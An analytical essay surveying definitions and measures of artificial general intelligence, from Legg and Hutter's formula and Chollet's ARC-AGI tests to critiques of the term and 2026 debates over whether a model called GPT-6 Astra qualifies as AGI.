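Two toy environments show how the formula works. In both, the agent presses a left or right button ten times and earns 0.1 for each correct press. In the "constant" environment, left is always correct. In the "alternating" environment, the correct button alternates, starting with left. Suppose the shortest programs for them are 3 and 4 bits long (real ones would be longer), which gives weights of 1/8 and 1/16.

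One agent always presses left. It earns 1 in the constant environment and 0.5 in the alternating one, so its score is 1/8 × 1 + 1/16 × 0.5 = 0.156. A second agent experiments by pressing left, then right. If the second press succeeds, it keeps alternating; otherwise, it presses left from then on. It loses one round in the constant environment and none in the alternating one, so its score is 1/8 × 0.9 + 1/16 × 1 = 0.175. The second agent is more intelligent by this measure because adapting to the alternating environment adds more to its score than experimenting in the constant one takes away.

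Nobody can calculate the score over all environments, because the sum has infinitely many terms and there is no general method for calculating K. To prove that a program is the shortest, one would have to rule out every shorter one. However long one waits, some of those will still be running, and no procedure can always tell whether such a program will ever finish. Legg and Joel Veness responded to this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They generated random programs to serve as environments, ran agents in them for a limited time and averaged the rewards. This gives a usable test, but only an estimate of the original score.

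The score also depends on the reference machine, the computer or programming language used to measure program length. Suppose another language has no convenient way to express alternation, so the alternating environment needs 6 bits, while the constant one still needs 3. The alternating environment's weight drops to 1/64. The agent that always presses left now scores 0.133 and the experimenter 0.128, so their ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed.

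A standard theorem partly limits the effect of the choice of machine. The shortest programs for the same environment in two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the languages. This difference hardly matters for very long programs, but the sum gives most weight to short ones, and a difference of only 10 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter proved that an unlucky choice of machine can make AIXI, Hutter's theoretical ideal agent, behave very badly. They called the 2007 measure "entirely subjective". One can still use the formula with a natural-looking reference machine, but the choice must be justified on grounds outside the theory.

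Ng has a different objection, that the definition fits poorly where there is no clear environment, goal or reward, as with a program that generates pictures. This objection is less damaging, because one can treat the request as the observation, the picture as the action and the customer's rating as the reward. Ng proposes calling a system intelligent with respect to a concept if it can take some examples and produce more that a chosen set of judges cannot tell from the originals. He accepts that a system with fixed weights that never learns anything could be highly intelligent by this standard, as could one that relies heavily on memorised answers.

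### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can give a system that skill by training it on enough practice data or by building the solution into it.

Suppose that three programs each win 80% of their games at an unfamiliar card game. One has played 20 practice games and another has played two million. The third has played none, but its programmers gave it a winning strategy. Their skill is equal, yet only the first has shown much ability to acquire a skill. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system does this. In simplified form, each task contributes

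(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience),

and the system's intelligence is the average over a stated range of tasks. Priors are the relevant knowledge that a system has before it starts, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the situations in the test differ from those it has already met. If they do not differ at all, the contribution is zero, since a system could succeed by repeating what it did before.

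If skill is 0.8, difficulty is 0.5 and priors are 10 units of information, a system that needs 10 units of experience scores (0.8 × 0.5)/(10 + 10) = 0.02. One that needs 990 units scores 0.4/1,000 = 0.0004, one-fiftieth as much. A system with 990 units of priors and 10 of experience would also score 0.0004, so a developer gains nothing by replacing experience with the same amount of built-in knowledge.

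Chollet also gave up the universality that Legg and Hutter wanted. He argued that a test should cover tasks that matter to people and allow only the knowledge that people have. Like theirs, his full formula relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so it is impossible to compute exactly. He therefore designed a test that holds priors and experience roughly constant, so that its score is a rough guide to efficiency.

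The result was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by colouring all enclosed areas yellow. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. The examples provide very little experience, and Chollet limited the necessary priors to what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from early childhood: objects and how they persist, goal-directed behaviour, small numbers and simple geometry. No puzzle requires language or facts about the world. He kept some puzzles secret so that nobody could prepare for them.

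These controls were imperfect. Developers could practise on the public puzzles, generate many similar ones, or have a program try huge numbers of possible rules. ARC-AGI-2, which Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation released in 2025, kept the format but used puzzles that are harder to solve by trial and error. The foundation checked that at least two people could solve each puzzle within two attempts. It also reports the cost per puzzle, so efficiency is again part of the result. According to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 54.2% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $15.72 each, and another solved 52.9% at $1.90. The first version cost about eight times as much per puzzle but scored only 1.3 percentage points higher. Newer models have since surpassed both scores. Cost is only a rough measure of efficiency as Chollet defines it, because it reflects computing rather than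 how much knowledge or experience a system needed.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small game-like worlds. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the system receives no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by acting. Human testers solve essentially all of these worlds. Because the system chooses its own actions, evaluators can compare how many it needs with how many people need. This comparison comes closer to measuring experience than a count of solved puzzles does.

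The test's set-up affects the result. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard test, which removes a model's reasoning after every move so that different companies' models can be compared fairly. It scored 99.9% under another set-up that keeps the reasoning. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also do badly, which is a reason to prefer the second score as a measure of what the whole system can learn.

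Khoja and Hiscott doubt that the older ARC puzzles isolate learning or reasoning. They describe an engineer who enlarged the grids without changing the rules and found that the models did much worse. They also report that leading models score 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual intelligence test, when the problems are described in writing. A failure on such a puzzle may therefore come from poor perception. This is consistent with Chollet's framework, which treats recognising objects as part of the core knowledge the test assumes, but it means a low score doesn't show whether a model lacks that knowledge or the ability to learn and reason. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the foundation's warning that even mastering ARC-AGI-3 would not prove a system to be AGI, because the test's worlds are closed and predictable in ways that the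 real world is not.

Ng objects to the definition itself. He treats the quality of a system's output and how efficiently the system learned as separate dimensions, so a system can be highly intelligent and still learn slowly. Chollet can answer that slow learners fail when the world changes. But a model's existing skills affect how dangerous it is, however it acquired them. A model that needed every virology paper ever written to become an expert can advise an attacker as well as one that needed ten. Learning efficiency also affects the danger, because it influences how much more the model could learn after its release, from its users or from further training.

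## Whether the term AGI should be kept

Some researchers conclude from the competing definitions that the term is flawed, but they disagree about why. Some hold that no intelligence is general, so the term describes nothing. Others argue that nobody can define it precisely, or that using it harms research and public debate. A person can reject one of these objections and still accept another.

### The claim that no intelligence is general

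Most definitions of AGI take people as the model of general intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) calls this a mistake. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who formerly led AI research at Meta, is a co-author. The paper argues that a general intelligence would have to be able to do, or learn to do, any task, while people can manage only a narrow range, mostly tasks that mattered to their ancestors' survival. On this view, human intelligence is specialised, so the term "human-level general intelligence" describes nothing.

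Their main example is chess. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best player in history, loses to programs that are no longer hard to write, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. In a podcast quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun explained that people are weak at chess because looking ahead means searching a huge tree of possible moves, and they don't have the memory for it.

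Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose a program is given three digits, each 0 or 1, and must guess a fourth. There are 16 possible four-digit sequences, and each three-digit beginning appears in two of them, once followed by 0 and once by 1. Whatever rule the program follows, it guesses right in exactly 8 of the 16. If it does better than chance on some sequences, it must do worse on the rest.

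This rules out a learner that beats every other learner on all conceivable problems. But the theorem gives every sequence equal weight, and real problems are not a random sample of the conceivable ones. Languages have grammar, for example, and unsupported objects fall. A system that exploits such regularities can do well on a very wide range of real problems.

In a public reply to LeCun in December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any practical system must specialise to some degree, but his standard was what a system could learn in principle. He considers brains and current AI models approximate Turing machines, which are mathematical models of a computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. In his view, both could learn anything computable with enough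 time, memory and data.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right that ability in principle is too weak a standard, since an old laptop with unlimited time and memory would meet it too. Hassabis makes a better argument, which is that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

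Goldfeder and colleagues' argument against the term AGI fails because it assumes that "general" means able to do everything. A general hospital doesn't treat every conceivable disease, but it still differs from an eye clinic. The researchers who took up the term wanted a contrast with systems such as Deep Blue, and human abilities provide one because people can do far more kinds of thing than Deep Blue could. Goldfeder and colleagues expect the objection that they are quarrelling over a word, and they reply that the word matters because a field that aims to copy people may neglect useful tasks that no person can do. That is a good reason not to stop at human abilities, but human breadth can still be a meaningful standard.

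Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, reaches a similar conclusion from child development. She told Scientific American, in *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, that there is no general intelligence, "artificial or natural", because different problems need different abilities and these can conflict. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, but their fast-changing minds make them poor long-term planners. Gopnik thinks similar limits apply to machines. Such limits may apply to any single learning process, but a developer can combine a flexible learner with a careful planner in one product, and performance-based definitions of AGI would apply to the product as a whole.

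### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI). An SAI can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and to perform useful tasks beyond human ability. It is measured by how quickly it acquires these skills and need not have them at the outset.

This is close to François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning, but speed is not the same as efficiency. A program that plays two million practice games in an hour learns fast but, by Chollet's measure, inefficiently. Goldfeder and colleagues also reject his use of human performance as the benchmark.

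SAI does badly on some of the tests that Goldfeder and colleagues apply to other definitions. They fault OpenAI's charter because an examiner would have to check an ever-growing list of tasks. Testing whether a system could learn to beat people at *any* human task would require the same list, and the examiner would also have to wait for the system to learn each task. Learning speed alone doesn't show how adaptable a system is either. A system that learns every task in a day each is more adaptable than a faster one that learns half of them in an hour each and can never learn the rest. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave "useful" undefined and say that the choice of meaning hardly affects their argument, but it would affect any attempt to apply the definition, since it determines which tasks outside human ability count.

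### The claim that the term cannot be made precise

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes a mathematical case against unqualified statements such as "this system is AGI". He writes the claim as

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B),

where A is the system, T is a family of tasks and μ is a probability distribution over T, which specifies how often each task comes up. Π measures performance and B is the budget of computing, time and other resources. The statement is true if A meets nine conditions, among them breadth, transfer of learning between tasks, robustness, and knowing how likely it is to succeed. The breadth condition is

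P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ,

which means that on a task τ drawn from μ, the system reaches the pass mark θ with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

Suppose δ is 5% and a system passes 98% of the tasks in a typical office, so it meets the condition. If the mix changes so that a tenth of the tasks are machinery repairs, all of which it fails, it passes only 0.9 × 98%, or about 88%, and no longer meets the condition, even though the system itself hasn't changed. Majumdar concludes that generality is a relation between a system and a distribution of tasks, and that calling a system AGI without naming the distribution is not a definite claim.

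His formal proof of this is weak. It compares a "distribution" of one task that the system does well with another of one task that it does badly. Few people would call success at a single task general, and he doesn't check that the system also meets conditions such as transfer. The office example supports the conclusion better.

He also claims more than he proves. According to the paper's abstract, "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can make a system lose its AGI status, but the theorem assumes a change larger than the tolerated failure rate δ. In the office example, making repairs 1% of the mix raises failures from 2% to about 3%, which is still within the limit. Failures exceed the limit only when repairs make up more than about 3% of the mix. A theorem about robustness has a similar fault, because its proof needs 1 ≤ 1 − δ, which is true only if the definition tolerates no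 failures.

He also derives from Rice's theorem that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. Under the theorem, no program can decide any non-trivial question about the behaviour of all other programs. But the theorem concerns programs that may run for ever, whereas Majumdar's systems have fixed budgets. With a finite list of tasks, an examiner could in principle run a system on each until the budget ran out. Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only a perfect method for all systems. A particular system may still be testable, just as engineers already check individual programs.

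Majumdar is right that a claim about AGI needs to specify the distribution of tasks, but a definition can do this. He allows claims about a stated class of distributions, so someone could define AGI as meeting the conditions on every mix of non-physical work in which no occupation exceeds 5% of the tasks. The choice of mix also matters less as systems improve, because a system that passes every task in the family meets the breadth condition under any distribution over those tasks. Majumdar's criticism that forecasts of AGI are "category errors" applies only to forecasts that don't specify what they predict.

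### The claim that the term does harm

Even if AGI were defined precisely, it could still be a bad goal for research. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that this goal distorts what researchers choose to work on. The paper starts from the premise that many researchers treat AGI as the field's single goal, and argues that pursuing it worsens six existing problems, which it calls traps.

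The term AGI can create an illusion of consensus, in which people who use the same word assume that they want the same thing. Its vagueness also encourages bad science, because a team can run an open-ended experiment and then present whatever it finds as a step towards AGI. Choosing which abilities count as intelligence looks technical but depends on values. Incentives or luck may decide which goals researchers pursue, as when they chase the top score on a popular test that poorly predicts usefulness. Developers build up "generality debt" when they call a tool general and put off deciding what it is for, which makes the tool hard to test under normal conditions of use. The people whom AI affects and experts in other fields also have little say, partly because only a few companies can afford the computing.

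The evidence for the first trap is strong, because existing definitions classify the same system so differently. For the other traps, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues rely on examples and earlier criticism. They don't compare research that aims at AGI with similar research that doesn't, so it is hard to say how much of the damage comes from the term. Companies would probably still compete for top scores if they called their goal "advanced AI".

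Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI with bringing disagreements about AGI into the open, but they argue that a better definition would leave two problems unsolved. The field would still have one goal when it needs many specific ones, and the term's cultural significance would still invite exaggeration, however carefully researchers used it. The first objection applies equally to SAI, which Goldfeder and colleagues want to make the central goal of AI research.

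Hanna and Bender (2025) make a more political version of the complaint in *The Myth of AGI*. They argue that the term's vagueness helps those who raise money with it, since investors and governments will pay for a technology that promises abundance without committing its sellers to anything definite. They add that the promise of AGI helps companies resist regulation, and cite a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025 but the Senate removed. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, explains that such promises last because nobody can check a promise to transform civilisation at some unspecified date. Insulin, by contrast, has a defined purpose, so people can see whether it works. Warnings of catastrophe may also help the sellers. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that these warnings, like the boosters'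 claims, support the picture of AI as supremely capable.

Some people do profit from the term, but that doesn't show that AGI is imaginary. Hanna and Bender also argue that a chatbot is proficient only at predicting words, but that one skill covers many tasks. Dropping the term can also benefit a company, since it can't fail to deliver AGI if it has stopped promising it. When Sam Altman dismissed the term in August 2025, he added that what matters is the continuing growth in ability (Newsio, 2025). If the harm comes from promises that nobody can check, attaching a date and a stated test to each promise would reduce it more than changing the name would.

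### The defence of a vague term

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defends the term by comparing AI development to a drive to the San Francisco Bay Area. People disagree about exactly where the Bay Area begins, but a driver leaving New York doesn't need to settle that, because every plausible boundary lies in the same direction. The differences matter only on arrival. Similarly, researchers and governments could use the term AGI to identify roughly what to prepare for while its definition remained open.

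This is a good answer to the objection that a term must be precise to be useful, but it also implies that the term becomes less useful as AI gets closer to what it describes. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks this has already happened. In *The term AGI is almost useless* (2026), she describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When AI was far from all of them, the term still indicated a general direction. Today's best systems satisfy some definitions and fall far short of others, so it no longer does.

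Toner's explanation is that AI abilities are jagged. If machines had progressed evenly, from the level of a schoolchild to that of a graduate, they might have met all the definitions of AGI at about the same time. Instead, they may meet them years apart. In Irving's analogy, the driver is now close enough that it matters which town each passenger wants to go to.

Toner and Irving can therefore agree about how vague words work. The term AGI is still adequate for a general remark that AI may one day do most human work, but not for a law or a contract, which needs a defined scope. Pei Wang, an AGI researcher, told Scientific American that no regulation could fit all the definitions.

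AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* goes further and argues that even crossing the AGI threshold would not matter in itself. It claims that a company's declaration of AGI would give businesses and policymakers no reason to act, because the economic effects depend on many other innovations and on how they spread. That is plausible for economic growth, which requires thousands of firms to reorganise their work. It is less convincing for misuse, because a single attacker with a sufficiently capable model need not wait for anyone else to adopt it.

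### Substitute terms

Toner advises people who expect AI to change the world to name the development that would cause the change. The choice of definition matters more as the expected date approaches. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, someone who expects powerful AI within a few years can double or triple the median forecast by changing the definition.

| Term | Condition | What it makes measurable | What it leaves out |
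|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | AI changes society as much as the industrial revolution did | Effects, such as economic growth | Which abilities cause the change |
| Powerful AI | AI is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks | Level of ability and length of independent work | How many fields count as "most" |
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would rather lose its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | The value of AI in one occupation | All other work |
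| Full automation of AI research | The leading AI company could dismiss its technical staff and slow its progress by less than 25% | How far AI progress depends on people | Abilities outside AI research |
| Self-sufficient AI | AI no longer needs people for energy, chips or anything else | Dependence on people | Harm that AI could do earlier |

"Transformative AI" avoids arguments about minds by referring only to effects. But like other definitions based on economic effects, it gives little warning, and the effects may not show up in the figures economists track. Toner reports that some people who have thought hard about this expect huge changes without extraordinary economic figures, and suggests watching energy output as well.

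Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he says that a discussion of risk should begin by being precise about the level of AI involved. He calls this level a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) explains as machines with Nobel-level ability in many fields. This description can apply before the abilities have had any effect, so it can serve as a warning. But "most relevant fields" is as open to interpretation as "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter.

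The automated coder is much narrower. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model, *AI Futures Model* (2025), equates it with the full automation of coding, but the table uses an easier condition from a later update by the project. Suppose a company produces 100 units of software with both engineers and AI, 60 with AI alone and 30 with engineers alone. It has an automated coder because it would rather keep the AI than the engineers, even though losing them would cut its output by 40%. If its research progress also fell by 40% without people, it would fail the test for full automation of AI research, which allows a loss of less than 25%.

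Both conditions concern what would happen if a company dismissed people, which outsiders can rarely observe. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that labour law makes layoffs a poor measure and proposed comparing spending on AI with engineers' pay. Spending is easier to check, but it falls when AI becomes cheaper, even if the AI has improved.

None of these terms is specific enough for a rule about publishing a model's weights, because a model might give dangerous help with a pathogen long before it could replace a company's programmers.

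Defining a milestone more precisely doesn't guarantee a more precise forecast. The AI Futures model has 33 parameters, one of which governs whether the length of the tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that this parameter alone could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Two forecasters who accept the same definition could still be two decades apart, but they would know that they disagreed about the trend rather than the definition.

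## Whether AGI has already arrived

The first prominent claims that AGI existed date from 2023, when the best system was OpenAI's GPT-4. Researchers at Microsoft wrote that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of AGI. Kahn recalls that critics accused them of hype. Even Sam Altman called the model "still flawed, still limited". After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president and the head of the chip maker Nvidia both said, with different degrees of caution, that AGI had arrived.

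### The argument from generality

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig dropped Microsoft's qualification as early as 2023. Their evidence, according to Musser, was that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas attributes this breadth to the demands of language. In people, language is a separate faculty, and someone who loses it through brain damage may still do mathematics or play chess. He says language models have no clean division between language and reasoning, so there is no limit to the kinds of thing one can ask them to do. A model can call on another program for tasks it does poorly.

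This is a good argument for breadth, but anyone who uses the term to mean human-level ability needs further evidence.

In early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy to machine learning, published a comment in Nature on general intelligence. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that they began by arguing that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike mind or superhuman ability. People count as generally intelligent even though no one is perfect or good at everything.

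Chen and colleagues then sorted the evidence into three tiers. The lowest requires ordinary literacy and conversation. In March 2025, researchers had found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the real person. The middle tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The top tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which hardly any people make. Chen and colleagues concluded that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and that people get credit for general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

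Several philosophers objected in the discussion below Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Tim Maudlin argued that a look-up table with a stored answer for every possible question could pass any typed test without being intelligent. He inferred that how a system produces its answers is relevant, and that it isn't mere bias to draw different conclusions from the same answers when they come from a machine. He compared this to recognising fruit in a shop, where a glance is enough until you learn that somebody has been making convincing fakes.

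Maudlin's example shows that intelligence can't consist in giving good answers. It is weaker evidence about actual models, because they now solve many problems their makers had never seen, and a lookup table small enough to exist could not hold answers to problems its makers had never seen.

Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues define AGI by the cognitive tasks people can do, but dismiss the requirement that it have a body as a bias in favour of humans. Chen and colleagues point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking kept all his intelligence after losing most of his movement. Story is right about the inconsistency, but leaving out physical tasks, as most other definitions do, easily fixes it.

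*Turing cycles* (2026) raises the more serious objection that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which has acquired meanings that the older phrase lacks, such as the autonomy in the definition in OpenAI's charter. Chen and colleagues deny that intelligence needs autonomy, and compare models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. Their reply defends the claim about intelligence, but not a claim about AGI as the charter defines it.

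### What Huang and Brockman meant

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, made his first claim of 2026 in March, on Lex Fridman's podcast. Fridman's unusual test for AGI was whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang thought this was already possible and said "I think we've achieved AGI", then added that Fridman hadn't required the company to last. According to R&D World, he was thinking of an app that goes viral and soon fades. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. A program that did only one thing could pass this test by luck, even though a great scientist with no talent for business would fail it.

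On 6 September, three days after Astra's release, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that he gave no definition this time. In the same post he advertised the Nvidia chips on which OpenAI had trained Astra, and Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. His financial interest doesn't make the claim false, but the claim can't be checked without a definition. TechSpot reports that on an earnings call that summer Huang had called the milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. The people who popularised the term AGI would have used "narrow AI" for a system that is good at certain tasks.

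Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more careful. In the spring he had said he was "70 to 80% there". At Astra's launch he told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's launch posts did not use the term, and Altman, who called it an "irrelevant marketing term", would say only that AGI was "sort of" here, Information Age reports.

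Brockman came closest to a definition in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He called AGI a "blurry thing" and expected one of three models (the previous one, Astra or the next one) to cross most people's threshold. He cares whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs. He considers it a detail whether that learning changes the model's weights or goes into a scratchpad, a set of notes the model keeps for itself.

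### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Much of the excitement about Astra came from its results in the game-like worlds of ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a lower score, 62.7%, came from a different harness, the program that shows the model each new state of the game and sends the model's moves back to the game.

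With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. If it discovers on move 12 that a door opens only after two switches are on, but doesn't write this down, it may have to discover it again. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. ARC Prize ran this harness using features that OpenAI designed for managing its models' memory, though some news reports called the harness OpenAI's own.

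Memory appears to explain most of the difference. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. At the lowest, it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. Less reasoning before each move lowered its score by only 1.9 percentage points when it could keep its earlier work.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions among the people who completed it, drawn from a group of about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected people to continue to need fewer actions. But the comparison counts only experience gained inside the game. François Chollet's definition of intelligence also considers what a system knew beforehand, and Astra's training gave it a great deal of knowledge that the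 volunteers lacked.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently, so it does not treat success in closed, predictable games as proof of AGI. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the test with the Standard harness, which Astra has not done. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that the test measures only one part of intelligence, and that the "general" in AGI probably means no single test will ever be enough.

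### Astra against the definitions

One answer to Walsh is to use many tests. The AGI Society, which links its research community's conference and journal, did this a week after the launch. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) compares Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950, including Turing's imitation game; the Coffee Test, in which a machine must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen; and the Employment Test, in which machines must do the jobs people do for pay.

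Much of the evidence needed for the comparison is missing or indirect. The imitation game results come from earlier GPT models, and there are no direct results for Astra on many other proposed dimensions of intelligence. The society also warns against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped put it into a form that a computer could check.

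The consultancy Forrester does say that AGI has arrived. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* applies a definition the firm published in August 2025, under which AGI pursues goals across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building tools. But the first of the definition's four stages requires only effective work within a specific domain under close supervision, which is hard to reconcile with either the "general" in AGI or the autonomy in the definition itself. Forrester also says that Astra wrote its own software tools while scoring 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize observed the tool-building in a separate set-up in which Astra could run code.

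| Definition | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: open-ended ability through language | One model handles law, programming, science and design | Met, as it was by earlier models |
| Google DeepMind's "Competent" level: at least the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | High scores in many fields, but mostly as shares of tasks solved, with no ranking against skilled adults | Plausible but unproven |
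| OpenAI's charter: highly autonomous and better than people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench | Not shown |
| METR: expert at nearly all non-physical work, including projects lasting months | No such project among the results that the AGI Society lists | Not shown |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100% in all ten mental domains | No official score; notes do not count as long-term memory | Very probably not met |
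| Google DeepMind's ten faculties: no faculty below the human level | Good tests are lacking for several faculties | Untested |
| ARC Prize: learns any human skill as efficiently as people do | Beats the human baseline in one kind of game | Met for that test only |
| Fridman's test: builds a $1 billion company | Huang described a possible app and made the claim months before Astra | Not shown |
| Forrester's first stage | Builds tools, learns within a session, collaborates unreliably | Met, according to Forrester |

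A verdict of "not shown" leaves open whether Astra would pass. Without a human result for the same tasks, nobody can tell whether a score of 41.4% on a collection of difficult tasks is better or worse than a typical employee's. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that she does not believe Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Her objection is a reason to withhold judgement on the unqualified claim that Astra is AGI, but some of the definitions are clear enough to determine whether Astra meets them.

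### Ten tasks and a bet

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage tried to agree in advance on what would count as evidence of AGI. Marcus doubts that AGI is close, while Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, expects rapid progress. In December 2024 they bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if it can, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. Both agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality.

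Ordinary adults might manage four of the tasks: following a new film and explaining its characters' motives, doing the same for a novel, writing accurate short biographies and obituaries, and learning almost any new video game within hours. Two need an expert: writing a persuasive legal brief without invented cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description. The remaining four are at the limit of human ability: writing Pulitzer-quality books, writing Oscar-quality screenplays, making Nobel-quality discoveries, and converting published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Developers may adapt a system to each task at modest cost, but ten completely separate systems would not count. A panel of judges will decide.

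The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes Marcus as saying after Astra's release that, as far as he knew, none of the tasks in the bet had been completed. He is a party to the bet, and some of the tasks now look within reach. Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that it could learn many simple video games, and its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the task of converting proofs. But the agreed trial for that task is much broader, covering 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and allowing no failures.

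Newer models have strengthened the case. In late November, the newsletter thezvi reported that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a central conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic had then used Claude to cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the proof is correct, the discovery is surely good enough for the bet. But the bet also requires little or no human involvement, and Alpoge shares the credit for the proof.

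Literary writing has improved less. The same newsletter calls AI models "remarkably bad" at it and quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who finds it very hard to get good prose from them even when they only have to continue a scene from an obscure detective story. Dan Hendrycks, however, considers Google's new Gemini Neon great at writing. If the judges reject both the books and the screenplays, an AI will have to succeed at all eight other tasks.

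Passing the test takes well above ordinary human ability. An AI must succeed at eight tasks, but only six of the ten are within reach of ordinary adults or experts, so it must also complete at least two of the four at the limit of human ability, which almost nobody could do. Forrester objects, with some justification, that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. Passing would be strong evidence for AGI, but failing would be weak evidence against it unless the AI failed at the tasks that ordinary adults can do.

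### Memory, reliability, data and creativity

Many arguments that AGI has not yet arrived are based on an ability that people have and current models lack. People who think it has arrived often reply that some humans lack that ability too.

Forrester concedes that Astra loses what it learns in a session when the session ends. Notes can make up for some of this, and Brockman told Stratechery that they had worked far better than anyone would have expected two years earlier. In the Daily Nous discussion, David Duffy compared language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, and did not think such deficits rule out general intelligence. Whether memory loss disqualifies Astra depends, as with Henry Molaison, on whether AGI only has to think or also has to manage by itself.

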